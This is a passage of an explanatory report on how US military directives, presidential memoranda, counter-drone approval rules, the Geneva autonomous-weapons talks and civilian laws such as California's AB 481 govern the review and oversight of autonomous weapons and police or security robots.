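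The exemption for defending bases and ships appears to cover the normal use of the Phalanx and the Patriot. Several of the worst known accidents involved these kinds of weapon, and an exemption based on the intended target doesn't protect an aircraft that the weapon mistakes for a missile. The argument for the exemption is that the military has decades of experience with such weapons and a crew facing a missile has no time for anything slower. The design and testing requirements still apply, the programme has to document why it is exempt, and commanders can't use the weapon in other ways without approval. But a robot that chose by itself to use pepper spray on a person would need both reviews, although pepper spray is much less deadly than a Patriot.

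If there is an urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. Even with a waiver, the requirements for design and testing apply. The directive sets no expiry date for the waiver, so a weapon could in principle stay in service without ever going through the reviews.

Almost everyone who checks a weapon under these rules works for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's independent test office evaluates the weapons it oversees, though with far fewer staff than before 2025. Since 2023, Congress has required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of changes to the directive, and a later law requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

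The public learns very little about how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the revision, the Pentagon declined to discuss how the process had applied to any particular weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision made approval easier by clarifying the steps. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would show whether reviewers ever turn anything down, and it would reveal much less to an enemy than details of a weapon's weaknesses, which can reasonably stay secret.

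For an audit published in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo. The audit did not test compliance with the directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the answers about monitoring are still worrying because a weapon can't pass its later review under the directive without a monitoring scheme.

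### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, required an update to the directive by 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. Designers can therefore still consult only the 2023 text, and nobody outside the government can say what will change. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

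The memorandum asks for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An emergency stop could meet that definition even if nobody approved the first shot. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for recognition software. The memorandum criticises America's competitors for paying little regard to human oversight, but it stresses the chain of command rather than repeating the directive's phrase about human judgement.

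Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. This protects a ship's defences from a supplier's bad update or a commercial dispute, but it also prevents a maker who discovers a dangerous fault after delivery from shutting the system down without approval. The clause followed a dispute in February and March, when the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

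Bloomberg News found a similar mixture in the targeting doctrine of April 2026. The doctrine says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but also that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Doctrine guides how commanders choose targets and doesn't approve weapons, so a new autonomous weapon would still be subject to the directive. The document is unclassified, but the newest public version dates from 2018.

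Congress could put some of these requirements into law, and a defence secretary could not then waive them by memo. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, but they will take effect only if they stay in the final defence bill. The committee's version would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would then both seek the weapons and test them, a conflict of interest that Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office to avoid. By early December, support for the command in the bill looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

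### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that bring down drones. The memo, described in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should grant temporary or conditional approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office.

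These weapons deserve particular attention because the ordinary safety review is one of the main checks on many of them. Those weapons don't need the directive's senior reviews because they either defend bases under an operator's supervision or only jam equipment.

The case for speed is strong. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), an urgent advisory issued in January, found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed to drones, according to the department's account. Repeating an identical test at every base also adds little. In Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026), a spokesman for the task force says the memo supports "lawful, safe, and effective" operations. The memo doesn't change the rules on when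 troops may use the weapons.

The main danger is in deciding what counts as the same use. Suppose a military service approves a gun for a desert base, and a base beside a town then asks for it. The gun and its settings are identical, but missed rounds would now fall on houses, and most small drones overhead would belong to hobbyists or farmers. A careful official would call this a material change, but the phrase leaves enough room for judgement that an official in a hurry might not.

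The memo also makes the risk of delay more visible than the risk of using the weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review takes six months, that the base has a 5% chance of a damaging drone attack in that time, and that the new system would stop the attack. Suppose one system in 50 has a fault that the review would catch and that would otherwise cause an accident. Skipping the review is then better only if the accident would be less than 2.5 times as harmful as the attack (0.05 ÷ 0.02). The comparison depends equally on both probabilities. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. But Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) describes a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, under which officials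 must record every delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it. The department's announcement mentions no matching report for an approval.

The corrected version also removed a line saying that a deputy general counsel would help coordinate a fielding review. It removed several references to that post, so the change is weak evidence that anyone has dropped the review itself.

The DoD Office of Inspector General may not find out how well the reviews work. In April 2026 it announced an evaluation of how the services were following the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June it renamed the study *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) and narrowed the objective to whether the systems work together. That is still useful to know, since poor data links contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown.

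### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its mine protocol limits how many scattered mines may fail to self-destruct, so the convention already has a fail-safe rule with numbers that a tester can check.

The talks on autonomous weapons have produced much more general language. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. A later draft went further, but American and Russian diplomats cut it back in early September 2026, during about 15 hours of closed talks. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which summarises Washington Post reporting, they removed:

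- a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a requirement for a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike
- a clause on taking ethical considerations into account.

One can reasonably object to "predictable", since a missile that follows a moving target is useful because nobody can predict its exact path. "Reliable" is harder to object to. It alone would not have stopped a bad weapon, but later negotiators could have attached a failure rate to it, as the mine protocol does for self-destruction. Deleting the word leaves them without that starting point. The lost check on targets would have protected people at a different stage, by giving someone a chance to catch errors in the target list.

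The expert group's final report still contained "elements for an instrument", which Human Rights Watch considered a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty within a year (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting those negotiations at the convention's review conference in November (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them, and the convention needs every member's agreement (Mother Jones, *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations*, 2026).

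The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

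The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Designers could apply a ban on targeting people more easily than a general duty of care, because they can set fixed limits on target speed and size for a weapon that may attack only missiles. The United States has long argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The duty to spare civilians does apply to them, but the law gives little guidance on how a machine should behave when its sensor or link fails.

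States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. In October, 163 countries supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Campaigners and willing governments achieved the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines in a similar way, after talks under the convention produced only restrictions. Neither the United States nor Russia joined that ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them could be much stricter, but it would not bind two of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

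For now, there are no new rules to verify compliance with. Countries that belong to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States does not belong but carries out its own legal reviews. Each government reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the results.

### Police and private security

These military rules do not bind police forces. California has one of the more detailed civilian laws, Assembly Bill 481, in force since 2022. Before a police force acquires or uses equipment on the law's list, its governing body, usually a city council or county board, has to approve a written policy at a public meeting. The list includes remotely piloted air and ground vehicles. A robot that patrols by itself fits this wording less clearly, though a council can add other equipment to the list.

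The council must find that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians. The police must publish an annual report on the equipment's use and costs, complaints and any policy violations, then hold a public meeting about it. The council reviews the policy every year. Residents of a Californian city can therefore learn more about their police force's robots than Americans can about the Pentagon's reviews. But the law governs only buying and use. It sets no requirements for error rates, interlocks or safe states, and no state engineer inspects the robot.

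San Francisco showed the strength and limits of this approach. On 29 November 2022 its Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill when a threat to life was imminent and outweighed any other option. The department said it could fit robots with explosives, as the Dallas police had done, but had no plans to arm them with guns. After a week of protests the supervisors reversed the decision, barred lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. Public scrutiny worked quickly, although the first vote had also been public. But the debate was mainly about whether police should have this power, and the policy's safeguards depended on senior officers' judgement. Even well-informed supervisors would therefore have learned little about what the robot would do after a fault.

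Product-safety rules cover only some robots that may use force. ISO 13482, the 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots, excludes military and "public force" robots. The European Union's machinery law excludes weapons and machines specially built for the military or police. It can cover an unarmed security robot in a warehouse, including its brakes, emergency stop and risk of crushing someone. A new version of the law, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that rely on machine learning. For most other machines, the maker assesses the design and declares that it complies. The authorities can ask for the technical file, but the maker doesn't have to publish it.

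In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a ground security robot before a company sells it. Workplace safety law requires employers to protect their staff from recognised hazards, so it protects the night guard more than a passer-by. A 2018 law also forbids people to fly a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. But the agency doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, so the law is unlikely to determine what a drone may do in a school corridor. Someone wrongly injured by a private robot would probably have to sue, and might first see the maker's test results in court.
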